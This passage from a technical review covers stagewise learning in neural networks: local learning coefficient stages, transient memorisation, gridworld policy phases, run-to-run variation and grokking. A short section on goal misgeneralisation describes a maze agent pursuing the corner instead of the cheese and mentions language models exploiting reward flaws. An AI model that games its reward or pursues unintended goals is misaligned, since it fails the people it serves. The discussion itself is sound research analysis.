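The second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned linear regression from examples. Each input contains pairs of *x* and *y* that follow a linear rule with some noise, and the network has to predict the next *y*. The rule changes with each input, so the network has to work it out from the pairs.

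| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | It predicted roughly zero for every input |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to infer the rule from the examples |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights began to shrink to zero |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Both trends continued |
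| 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.56 | No matching change found |

A network that ignores the examples does best by guessing zero, because the hidden rules average out to zero. A language model that uses only the current token does best by predicting from bigram frequencies. Both networks therefore started with the best prediction that needs no context.

Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the long fall in the LLC happens partly because some normalisation weights fall to zero. These weights scale each dimension of the network's internal activity before it reaches the output layer. When one is zero, that dimension is cut off from the output layer, and other weights that affected the output only through it can vary freely. The researchers have no comparable explanation for the dip in the language model's LLC between steps 6,500 and 8,500. That dip is small compared with the earlier rises,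 so the evidence for it depends more on the precision of the estimates.

Some boundaries are more secure than others. At four of the eight, the LLC switches between rising and falling, so the curve has a turning point whatever time axis or threshold the researchers use. These are steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model and steps 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression model. At the other four, the LLC moves in the same direction before and after, so the boundary depends on how flat the curve has to be to count as a pause. On a logarithmic time axis, a rise of 0.001 per step has a slope of 0.9 at step 900 but 17 at step 17,000, so a given pause is harder to detect late in training.

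The match between stages and changes is encouraging because the LLC was computed without reference to bigrams or attention heads. A comparison against randomly placed boundaries would make it more convincing, since a network changes in so many ways early in training that most long stretches of that period will contain a notable change. The LLC seems to have an advantage over statistics based on second derivatives, which did not reveal such clear boundaries in the regression model.

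The paper's earlier title said that degeneracy (the property that a low LLC indicates) "drives" development. The current title only mentions both, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive and leaves a causal link to future work. This caution is fair, because the evidence comes from two runs in which one curve lines up with several others.

### Solutions that appear and then fade

If complexity and loss compete, changing the balance between them should change how training proceeds. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested this on a similar regression task in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They drew the hidden rules from a fixed list of *M* rules and trained separate transformers, each with 2.65 million weights, for values of *M* from 1 to 32,768 and for an endless supply of new rules.

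A network can solve this task either by memorising the list and choosing the rule on it that best fits the examples, or by using ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the rule from the examples alone and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. Suppose the rule is a single number that multiplies *x*, the list contains only 1 and −2, and the network is given one example, *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.8. With the noise level used in the experiment, memorisation gives an estimate of 1.00 and ridge regression gives 0.8/1.125, or 0.71. Memorisation is more accurate when the rule comes from the list, but ridge regression is far more accurate if the true number is, for example, 0.7.

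The transformers took one of three routes, depending on the length of the list:

- With very few rules, they went straight to memorisation.
- With 16 to 128 rules, they first came to behave like ridge regression and then moved on to memorisation. Their loss on new rules fell and later rose again.
- With 362 rules or more, they arrived at ridge regression and stayed there.

Lists of 182 and 256 rules led to something in between.

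Carroll and colleagues explain the detour in terms of free energy. Memorisation always has the lower loss on the training rules, but its advantage shrinks as the list gets longer, because a long list of random rules increasingly resembles an endless supply. Memorisation should also become more complex, since the network has more to store. At intermediate lengths, ridge regression is simpler but has a higher loss, so it should prevail early in training and give way to memorisation later.

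Their LLC estimates for fully trained networks fit this account. The memorising networks' LLC rose with the number of rules and overtook that of the ridge networks at about the list length where the detour begins. This is a better test than the timing of stages in a single run, because the theory predicts where the detour should appear. But the estimates stopped rising above 32 rules, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. They suggest the networks may have only partially memorised the longer lists.

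The theory fits the results for long lists less well. A Bayesian learner would always abandon ridge regression eventually, because any advantage in loss outweighs any added complexity once *n* is large enough. The real networks never abandoned it. Limited capacity, too little training or a true difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning could each explain this, but Carroll and colleagues could not determine which was responsible.

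### Policy stages in a gridworld

Elliott and colleagues took the theory to reinforcement learning. In place of the loss they use the regret,

$$G(w) = R_{\max} - R(w)$$

where *R*(*w*) is the expected return of the policy with weights *w* and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the best return possible. They proved a version of the free-energy formula with *G* instead of *L*. The proof has to deal with data that come from the agent's own earlier policies, so it reweights each episode by how likely the policy in question would have been to produce it.

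They tested the predictions on an agent (a mouse) that moves one square at a time through a 13-by-13 grid towards a goal (a piece of cheese). Walls take up the border, which leaves 11 by 11 squares for the mouse and the cheese. If the mouse reaches the cheese after *T* steps, it earns γ<sup>*T*−1</sup>, where γ is the discount factor.

The position of the cheese depends on a second setting, α. With probability α, the cheese is equally likely to be on any square, and otherwise it is in the top left corner. At α = 0.6, it is in the corner in about 40% of episodes. There are only 14,520 combinations of positions, so the researchers could compute the regret exactly instead of estimating it from play.

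The agents, which were deep convolutional networks trained by a basic policy-gradient method called REINFORCE, tended to stay with one policy for a long time and then change to another quickly. After a brief random start, the main policies were:

- **π1**: move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- **π2b**: take a shortest path to the top left corner, and pass through the cheese if it lies on one.
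- **π3**: take a shortest path to the cheese, which is optimal.

An agent that follows π2b never reaches cheese that is below it or to its right. Elliott and colleagues also defined a policy π2a, which heads for the corner and ignores the cheese.

A program classified each agent's policy at each checkpoint. It treated the policy as a list of action probabilities, four for each of the 14,520 combinations, and measured the distance from that list to the nearest policy that fits each description. An agent counted as in a phase if the distance was below 15% of the largest possible distance. The researchers report that a range of other cutoffs gives similar transition points. Using a fixed rule is much clearer than drawing boundaries by eye. The learning rate was constant, so a learning-rate schedule can't have produced the plateaus. The phases describe only the agent's behaviour, whereas the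 LLC is the internal measure.

For 25 agents trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the average estimates were:

| Policy | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| π1 | 28 | 6 |
| π2b | 126 | 47 |
| π3 | 329 | 85 |

The regret dropped at each transition while the LLC rose, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call opposing staircases. They chose this combination of α and γ because it produced the largest share of runs with two transitions, so other settings don't always show the pattern as clearly. They trained 14 or 15 agents for each of twelve combinations. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, all the agents skipped π2b and moved directly from π1 to π3. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, only some agents skipped π2b.

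The rise in the LLC may partly be an effect of how the estimator works. It measures how much the regret grows when the weights move at random. Random changes can improve a poor policy but not an optimal one, and a poor policy also has less room to get worse. The estimate would therefore probably rise somewhat whenever an agent improves. This effect can't fully explain the changes in the LLC, because the LLC also fell gradually within π3 in every run, although the regret hardly changed. The network seems to have found a simpler way to produce the same behaviour.

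### Does gradient descent behave like Bayesian updating?

The free-energy argument describes a Bayesian learner, whereas gradient descent updates a single set of weights using only the local gradient. All three teams, which share Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and Daniel Murfet as co-authors, acknowledge that nobody has worked out how the two are related. The best support for a link comes from Zhongtian Chen and colleagues, who found rapid transitions between the same kinds of solutions under both procedures in small autoencoders. The maze experiments allow a few further checks.

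The predicted timing is far off if one takes it literally. The agents played 9,600 episodes for every update, so a switch after 8,900 episodes should happen within the first update. A formula that Elliott and colleagues fitted to their runs puts the change from π1 to π2b at

$$\text{step} = -180 + 688\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is about step 990 for α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. By then the agent has played some 9.5 million episodes. The assumed regret gap of 0.1 is not to blame. Averaging over all the positions in the maze gives a gap of roughly 0.14, which would make the switch even earlier.

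This doesn't refute the theory, because rewards have no natural unit. If the cheese were worth 0.001 points instead of 1, the task would be the same, but the regret gap would be a thousand times smaller and the predicted switch much later. So the theory can firmly predict only how the timing of an agent's switch should vary between settings, not when the switch will happen. A language model's loss, by contrast, is a log probability and has a fixed scale.

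One such comparison contradicts the free-energy prediction. When α rises from 0.4 to 0.7 at γ = 0.98, the regret gap between π1 and π2b grows from about 0.12 to 0.15, because π1 usually misses cheese that isn't in the corner. With the same difference in complexity, the larger gap should make the switch happen about a quarter earlier, but in the fitted formula it happens later, at step 1,060 instead of 850. This may be because REINFORCE, as used here, learns nothing from an episode without reward. An agent with π1 nearly always finds cheese in the corner and seldom finds it elsewhere, so a higher α leaves it with fewer useful episodes. The delay would then come from the training method, which the free-energy formula doesn't account for.

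The skipped phases fit the theory better. Call the regret saved by moving from π1 to π2b *A*, and the regret saved by moving from π2b to π3 *B*. The matching increases in the LLC are 98 and 203. At some amount of data π2b has the lowest free energy only if

$$\frac{98}{A} < \frac{203}{B}$$

that is, if *B* is less than about 2.1 times *A*. Otherwise π3 overtakes π1 before π2b does. A higher α increases *B* more than *A*, since π2b fails only when the cheese is away from the corner. A higher γ reduces the benefit of reaching the corner faster, which is part of *A*. Skipping should therefore be most common when both are high, and that is where it happened. The exact threshold doesn't fit as well. For the setting with the clean staircases, *B* is roughly 2.6 times *A*, so π2b should not have appeared there at all. Given how much the LLC estimates vary between agents, this is a mild failure.

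A deeper difficulty is that the theory compares local minima, and the plateaus may not be minima. When an agent with π1 stands directly below the cheese, even a slightly higher probability of moving up would reduce its regret. So π1 is not the best policy even among similar policies. Its weights could be at a local minimum only if no small change to them raised that probability, which seems unlikely in such a large network. In the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, for example, the plateaus occur near a saddle point, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others.

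Some direct evidence for saddle points comes from *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026), which studied a transformer that learned to predict line breaks by counting characters. During the transition, the attention weights changed along only a few directions, and a direction in which the loss curves downwards briefly appeared. Smaller initial weights made the transition slower. The initial weights matter a great deal in the saddle-point account, whereas in the Bayesian account they could affect learning only through the prior, whose effect doesn't grow with the amount of data.

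The falling LLC in the regression transformer is also hard to reconcile with Bayesian updating. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, both the loss and the LLC fell. Ignoring the smaller terms in the formula, a solution with lower loss and lower LLC has lower free energy at every sample size, so a Bayesian learner would never have preferred the earlier solution. Gradient descent presumably reached the earlier solution first because it was easier to reach. Hoogland and colleagues note that a drop in complexity at constant loss would lower the free energy, but they regard a full explanation of these stages as an open problem.

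Changing the batch size would be a simple way to distinguish the two accounts. If the amount of data sets the timing, an agent that plays twice as many episodes per update should switch after half as many updates. If the timing depends on how long gradient descent takes to leave a saddle, the number of updates should change much less. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for induction heads falls between these predictions, since larger batches needed fewer updates but more text.

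The LLC can still help find stages even if the Bayesian explanation for them is wrong. But the estimates don't show that networks change because a more complex solution's better fit has come to outweigh its added complexity. Carroll and colleagues cautiously say that some principle qualitatively resembling the Bayesian one seems to be at work, and that its precise form is unknown.

### Goal misgeneralisation in the maze

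Elliott and colleagues also use their result to interpret goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues something other than what its designers intended. If they had stopped the run they show in detail at step 2,000, the agent would have had policy π2b, which walks efficiently to the top left corner and takes the cheese only when it lies on the way. On their reading, this agent has a simpler policy that a Bayesian learner would prefer for that amount of data, even though the optimal policy gets more reward, so it isn't just an unfinished version of the optimal agent.

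In this maze, further training solved the problem, and any account in which agents learn about the corner first would predict the same behaviour at step 2,000. When α = 0, however, the cheese is always in the corner during training. Heading for the corner and heading for the cheese earn the same reward, so more training of the same kind offers no extra reward for switching. Earlier work with a similar maze found that such agents go to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. A preference for simple solutions could explain this behaviour, and that explanation would not depend on when training stops.

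Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to language models that exploit flaws in their reward and to agents that seek resources regardless of their task, but they have no experiments on either.

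## Whether the same phases recur across runs and tasks

Some of Elliott and colleagues' maze agents went through all three policies, and others skipped the middle one. Both groups went through the policies they shared in the same order, so whether they had the same phases depends on whether every phase has to appear.

### Four kinds of recurrence

A claim that phases recur can mean any of four things:

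- *Same content*: the networks learn the same things, or come to rely on the same parts of the input.
- *Same order*: the phases that two runs share come in the same sequence.
- *Same timing*: the transitions happen at the same point in training.
- *Same number*: the runs have equally many phases.

The maze agents that skipped a policy went through fewer phases, but in the same order. The three language models that Bayazit and colleagues studied learned similar things, but at different times and in different numbers of phases. All three learned subject–verb agreement, but Pythia did so within about 4 billion tokens, with a small bend in its curve at 1 billion, while OLMo took three steps, the last near 33 billion. Phases can also occur at the same time in two runs that have learned different things. If both runs cut the learning rate at step 50,000, both will slow down there, whatever each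 has learned by then.

Timing also depends on the unit used to measure training. Under Aoyama and colleagues' formula, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens when the batch is larger.

### How averages mislead

Suppose a measure jumps from 0 to 1 once in each of five runs, at step 1,000 in the first, step 2,000 in the second, and so on up to step 5,000 in the fifth. The mean across runs rises by 0.2 at each jump. With several hundred runs and evenly spread jumps, the mean would be practically a straight line, and a reader would conclude that the change is gradual even though it is abrupt in every run.

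Now suppose the measure starts at 1 and also falls by 0.2 per thousand steps in all five runs, perhaps because they share a learning-rate schedule.

| Step | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D | Run E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
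| 4,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each run is always either falling or jumping, so none has a plateau, even though the mean at these checkpoints looks like a single plateau lasting all of training.

Plotting every run separately avoids both mistakes. Some researchers instead align the curves at their steepest rises before averaging them. This recovers a real jump, but it also creates one from pure noise, because every noisy curve has a steepest rise.

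### The chance that three orders agree

In Beylier and colleagues' three versions of Pong, attention went to the displayed scores, the ball or balls, the opponent's paddle and the agent's own paddle, in that order each time. Four objects can come in 4! = 24 orders. If each version's order were random and independent of the others, the second and third versions would both match the first with probability

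$$P = \left(\frac{1}{24}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{576} \approx 0.0017$$

However, the three versions are far from independent. They have the same visuals, so an object that is large or bright in one is large or bright in all. Their agents have the same architecture, so they probably start with similar attention before training. The agents also learn with the same algorithm, which collects data in the same way and might leave the paddle near the middle of the screen early on in every version.

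Each of these could fix part of the order for all three versions. If untrained networks always attend to the scores first, only three objects are left to order, and the chance of agreement rises to (1/6)², or 1/36. If the agent's own paddle must also come last, because it matters little until the agent moves, the chance is 1/4. If size and contrast determine the whole order, agreement is certain. Counting the two balls as one object also makes a match more likely.

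A better test would change one shared feature at a time, for example by enlarging the ball, moving the scores or using DQN instead of A2C, and check whether the order stays the same. Training more agents per version would not help, because they would share the same screen and algorithm.

### Maps of training from hidden Markov models

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, compared runs without choosing in advance what each phase should contain. They computed 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model to them. This kind of model assumes that a process is always in one of a few unobserved states, and that the next state depends only on the current one:

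$$P(s_t = k \mid s_{t-1} = j) = A_{jk}, \qquad z_t \mid (s_t = k) \sim N(\mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here *s*ₜ is the state at checkpoint *t*, *A* contains the probabilities of moving between states, and *z*ₜ is the list of statistics. Each state *k* has its own average μₖ and spread Σₖ for these statistics. After fitting the model to many runs together, researchers can assign each checkpoint to a state and map the routes the runs took through the states.

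Besides masked language modelling, they studied four tasks, with 40 runs of each. In modular addition, a small transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. In sparse parities, a network has to find the three bits that matter in a string of 40. The other two tasks were image classification on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. For each of these four tasks, the table gives the average distance between two runs' shares of time in each state, and the *R*² of a regression that uses those shares to predict when a run converges.

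| Task | Map | Distance between runs | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Forked | 0.496 | 0.98 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | Single route | 0.038 | 0.51 |
| Sparse parities | Forked | 0.183 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 images | Single route | 0.028 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 images, destabilised | Forked | 0.806 | 0.91 |
| MNIST digits | Single route | 0.063 | 0.05 |

In modular addition, some runs converged thousands of epochs before others. The fastest runs went straight from the starting state to the state with low loss, while others passed through one or two extra states. Hu and colleagues call these states detours because some runs skip them and runs that spend more time in them tend to converge more slowly.

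The training set-up, as well as the task, affected whether runs took different routes. When Hu and colleagues restored the normalisation layers and reduced the batch size, the transformer learned modular addition about 30 times faster, and all 40 runs took the same route. When they removed the normalisation and the shortcut connections from the CIFAR-100 network, its single route split into a fast branch, used by 29 of the 40 runs, and a slow one, used by 12. (These add up to 41, so one run must have used both.) The mean convergence step was 3,530 on the fast branch and 7,260 on the slow one. The phases reported for a task may therefore apply to only one way of training on it.

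The *R*² values are high partly because a run that converges late must spend more of its time in the states before convergence. The regression therefore describes convergence rather than forecasting it, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

A single route also shows only that the runs changed alike, not that they changed in stages. A hidden Markov model will divide even steady growth into consecutive states, so if a quantity grows steadily from 1 to 5 in every run, all the runs will pass through the same states in the same order. This may apply to the stable CIFAR-100 runs, where the size of the weights grew from each state to the next.

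### Fifty language-model runs

Van der Wal and colleagues applied the same method to PolyPythias, their set of ten training runs with different seeds for each of five Pythia sizes. They used five states for every model to compare sizes. The table gives the average training step, in thousands, at which each change of state occurred, with the spread across seeds.

| Weights | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
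|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million, without two outliers | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

(The paper's text puts the first change near step 1,000 and the next two before step 10,000, which these figures contradict.)

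Within each of the four smaller sizes, the changes happen at similar times across seeds. The timing varies more between sizes, with the second change coming anywhere from step 18,000 to step 42,000. A single route through five states always has four changes, so the shared number of phases is not a finding.

Even the agreement on timing may come from a gradual drift common to all the runs. In the smallest models, the last three boundaries divide the rest of training into pieces of 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. One would expect such even pieces from cutting up a gradual change, although the pieces are less even at other model sizes. All 50 runs also share a learning-rate schedule. How much the probes' directions turn between checkpoints, which is measured separately, roughly follows that schedule, peaking near step 2,000, when the warm-up ends, and then declining.

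Two runs of the largest size, seeds 3 and 4, had spikes in the loss and sudden drops in accuracy. They were the only runs whose final accuracy on any of four tests was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both entered the third state early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and later returned to an earlier state, so a study that trained only seed 3 would have reported a different sequence of phases.

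For the largest size, the time spent in each state predicted final accuracy with an *R*² of 0.99, but the two outliers dominate this result. With only ten runs and four independent predictors, even unrelated data would give an *R*² of about 0.44 on average. The prediction also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to be of much use for stopping a bad run.

Training runs can follow similar trajectories but still answer individual questions differently. On the science questions, the runs' agreement with the original run of the same size peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 as the models improved. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the models may all have chosen the same wrong default answer at first.

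### Seeds that end up with different abilities

Seeds can differ in much more than timing. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers with 50 seeds per data set to turn statements into questions. The correct question for "The dog that can swim will bark" is "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A network that moves the first auxiliary verb instead of the main one would produce "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The training questions fitted both rules, so only new kinds of sentences could show which rule a network had learned.

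All the networks handled familiar kinds of sentences perfectly, and their training losses were alike. On the new sentences, some runs settled at 100% and some at 0%, while others swung between the two rules throughout training. To measure these swings, Qin and colleagues averaged the change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} |Acc_t - Acc_{t-1}|$$

With 150 checkpoints, a single jump from 0 to 1 gives a value of 0.007, while a run that alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 at every checkpoint gives about 0.4. In the main experiments, every run with a low value had committed to one of the two rules.

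The training data affected which rule the networks learned. Besides forming questions, the networks had to copy statements. When none of these statements had a clause inside the subject, like "that can swim", no run learned the correct rule. When all of them did, most runs learned it. When 10% lacked such a clause, the stable runs split into two groups, at 0% and 100% accuracy. The runs on that data set therefore don't share a single sequence of phases, and the mean over all 50 would describe hardly any of them.

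Zhao and colleagues ran the same task with 80 seeds and found that the split also depends on model size. Three-layer networks clustered around 70% on the new sentences, whereas most six-layer networks reached 100% and some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer networks had reached 100% and the rest had scored 0%, the two sizes would have had about the same mean, even though no six-layer network scored near 70%.

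Averaging can also hide improvement. In their counting task, which used 250 seeds at each network size, the mean score fell over some ranges of size as networks grew, although successful runs kept improving. For instance, if half the runs succeed with an average score of 0.80 and the rest score zero, the mean is 0.40. If a larger network succeeds in only 40% of runs but those average 0.90, the mean drops to 0.36.

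Runs with different seeds may also agree again once there is enough data. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with a partly reset language model, the 80 copies split into two groups when exam questions made up 10% of the training mix. With more than 20% exam questions, every copy performed at or above chance.

### The order in which language models learn

Studies that compare different language models report much more agreement, at least about the order of the phases. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested 1,418 checkpoints on about 78,000 words in sentences that the models had not seen in training. They compared the models' predictions with those of *n*-gram models, which predict a word by counting how often it followed the preceding *n* − 1 words. The predictions first resembled word frequencies,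 then two-word statistics, then three-word statistics and so on.

This order held for models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and for two training data sets. It also held for Mamba and RWKV, which lack a transformer's attention heads, so the heads can't be necessary for it. Changing the random seed made little difference, apart from some variation in the first ten steps and one odd checkpoint late in a GPT-2 run.

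This order makes sense because a network can estimate the frequency of a common word from little text, whereas most five-word sequences are rare. Any system that learns to predict words from examples may have to follow roughly this path. The choice of measure also matters for anything other than *n*-gram statistics. Michaelov and colleagues correlated the models' predictions with how similar in meaning a word is to its context. With one set of word vectors, this correlation peaked at about the same time as the correlation with word frequency, and with another set, at about the same time as the correlation with three-word statistics.

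Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, covered a wider range of skills by designing 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks, such as translating a word and putting it in uppercase. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model and recorded when its accuracy on a task first exceeded 80%. Copying came first, followed in rough order by changes of case, word endings, translation and harder combinations.

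They ranked the tasks by this date for each of ten models from four families, then correlated the rankings for all 45 pairs of models. The mean correlation was 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.93. The correlation was 0.87 even between Amber, which was trained mostly on natural language, and Crystal, which was trained on a code-oriented mixture.

These correlations may overstate the agreement about order, because Liu and colleagues tied all the tasks that a model never learned for last place. If two models learn the same five of ten tasks in unrelated orders, the other five tasks share rank 8 in both lists. The expected correlation between the lists is then 62.5/72.5, or 0.86, although the models agree only on which tasks are too hard. Tasks that involved spelling a word backwards mostly stayed at zero accuracy, so the problem does occur here, though its size is unclear. Calculating the correlation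 over only the tasks that both models learned would avoid it.

The agreement also depends on the threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead dated each skill by when a model reached 80% of its own best accuracy, the mean correlation fell to 0.50 and the lowest to 0.08. They argue that this version is misleading because a weak model can reach 80% of a very poor best score early. The objection is fair, but it means the stable order is the order in which models reach a fixed level of accuracy, not necessarily the order in which they start to learn each skill.

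Composite tasks came no earlier than either of their parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite came before one part, and in three it came before both. If the order were random, with two parts and no ties, the composite would come last in only about 25 of 76 cases, so the pattern is much stronger than chance. The scoring explains some of this pattern. If a model gets each of two steps right with probability *p*, independently, it gets the composite right with probability *p*², which exceeds 0.8 only when *p* exceeds 0.89. The composite would therefore cross the threshold later even if combining the steps required no extra learning.

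### Whether early data change the order

Changing the early training data can speed up learning without necessarily changing its order. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on logical derivations before ordinary text, then tested it on 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks. It reached a mean accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model that started from random weights. The model that started from random weights finished at 77.3%, so its accuracy must have dropped after reaching 80%, unless the two figures use different averages. The size of the speedup is uncertain because each condition had only one full run.

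The gains were largest in word endings, reading comprehension and composite tasks. Uneven gains could move some skills ahead of others, but category averages can't show whether they did. Cheng and colleagues mainly report speed and final accuracy. Ranking the 17 tasks by when the model learned them in each condition would test this directly. The evidence so far suggests that skills appear in the same order despite large differences in the data mixture, but Qin and colleagues' results show that a change in sentence structure can prevent a skill from appearing at all.

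### Missing comparisons

None of these studies applied the same internal measure and the same rule for drawing phase boundaries to both game-playing agents and language models. The attention profile requires labelled objects on a screen, and the prefix-matching score requires attention heads. Researchers have estimated the local learning coefficient for both kinds of network, but they used regret for the maze agents and prediction loss for the transformers, with different sampler settings.

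Effective rank would be easier to compare between language models and Atari agents. One could feed the same set of screens to every checkpoint of an Atari agent and check whether the rank falls, rises and falls again, as Li and colleagues found in language models. Hidden Markov models of weight statistics would also work for both, if the number of states could differ. A match would be more convincing if both networks were trained at a constant learning rate, because a shared learning rate schedule could otherwise produce the match.

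The comparisons within each field have gaps too. The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million weights. The timing of the states varied most at that size, and nobody knows whether it varies more or less in larger models. To separate the effects of starting weights and data order, one could train ten sets of starting weights on each of ten data orders, which would take 100 runs.

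## How internal phases relate to changes in behaviour

An internal change can come before a change in behaviour, with it, after it, or without one. Earlier cases fit each of these:

- *Before*: in Breakout, agents' attention moved to the ball and paddle before their scores rose noticeably.
- *With*: in small language models, induction heads formed in the same window in which in-context learning improved.
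- *After*: AlphaZero's opening moves began to change at about 25,000 steps and many chess concepts became readable at about 32,000, although the second date is rough.
- *Without*: the LLC of maze agents kept falling while their policy stayed optimal.

The order in which internal and behavioural changes appear can depend on which internal measure a researcher chooses, even within a single training run. The clearest example is grokking, a long delay between fitting the training examples and generalising to new ones.

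### A network that adds on a circle

The standard test case for grokking is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Each update used all the training pairs, so one epoch was one update. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. Networks with other seeds did the same.

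The researchers then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle, using the cosine and sine of *wa* and *wb*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets the frequency. Angles that differ by a full turn are equivalent, so the network never has to subtract 113. It combines the two angles with a school formula,

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

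and a matching one for the sine. Every possible answer *c* then gets the score

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

which is highest when *c* is the correct answer.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With *k* = 14 alone, for example, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998 and the correct answer scores 1. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by 8 scores 1.4.

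To check this account, Nanda and colleagues kept only these frequencies in the network's outputs, and the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry the frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

### What happened before the jump

Knowing the five frequencies, the researchers could go back through training and measure how much the network relied on them. They used two versions of the loss:

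- *Restricted loss* keeps only the five frequencies in the outputs. It falls when the trigonometric circuit gets better at the task by itself.
- *Excluded loss* removes the five frequencies and keeps the rest, and the researchers compute it on the training pairs. It rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers and starts relying on the circuit.

| Epochs | Phase | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
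|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Clean-up | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For about 8,000 epochs, the circuit grew while the network's answers to new pairs hardly improved. The outputs still contained the memorised solution, which is useless for pairs outside the training set. Suppose the circuit raises the score of the correct answer by 3, but leftovers of memorisation raise a wrong answer by 5, so the network gets the pair wrong. If the circuit's contribution grows to 4 and the leftovers shrink to 3.5, the network gets it right, although neither part has changed suddenly. The jump in test accuracy was the end of a gradual internal change. The test loss, which is continuous, also dropped suddenly, so marking each answer simply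 right or wrong can't fully explain the jump.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the slow replacement to weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update and so favours a solution that works with smaller weights. Their networks took much longer to generalise with less weight decay and never did so without some form of regularisation. But with enough training data, the delay disappeared and the training and test losses fell together.

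The excluded loss began to rise thousands of epochs before the jump, but the Gini coefficient, which measures how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, rose sharply only during clean-up. Someone who had tracked only the Gini coefficient would have concluded that the internal change and the change in behaviour happened together.

The two losses also can't be calculated until training ends, because the researchers took the frequencies from the finished network. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) used measures that don't need these frequencies. At intervals during training, they fitted a separate output layer to the hidden representations, using only the training pairs, and tested it on held-out pairs. They also measured what share of the hidden layer's variation depended only on the sum of the two numbers.

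In 20 new networks with one hidden layer, trained on addition modulo 31, held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90% between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a window fixed in advance. Training accuracy was perfect throughout, and training loss varied by less than 8%. With a refitted output layer, held-out accuracy reached 90% over 3,000 updates earlier than with the network's own output layer, so the hidden layer contained the information needed for correct answers long before the network's own output layer used it well. The share of variation that depended only on the sum rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

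However, the training method was unusual. Apart from weight decay, each update had a fixed length no matter how small the gradient was, which keeps the weights moving when the loss is flat. The experiment shows that hidden features can improve during a plateau in the loss, but they might improve much less with an ordinary optimiser.

### A finite-size test of grokking

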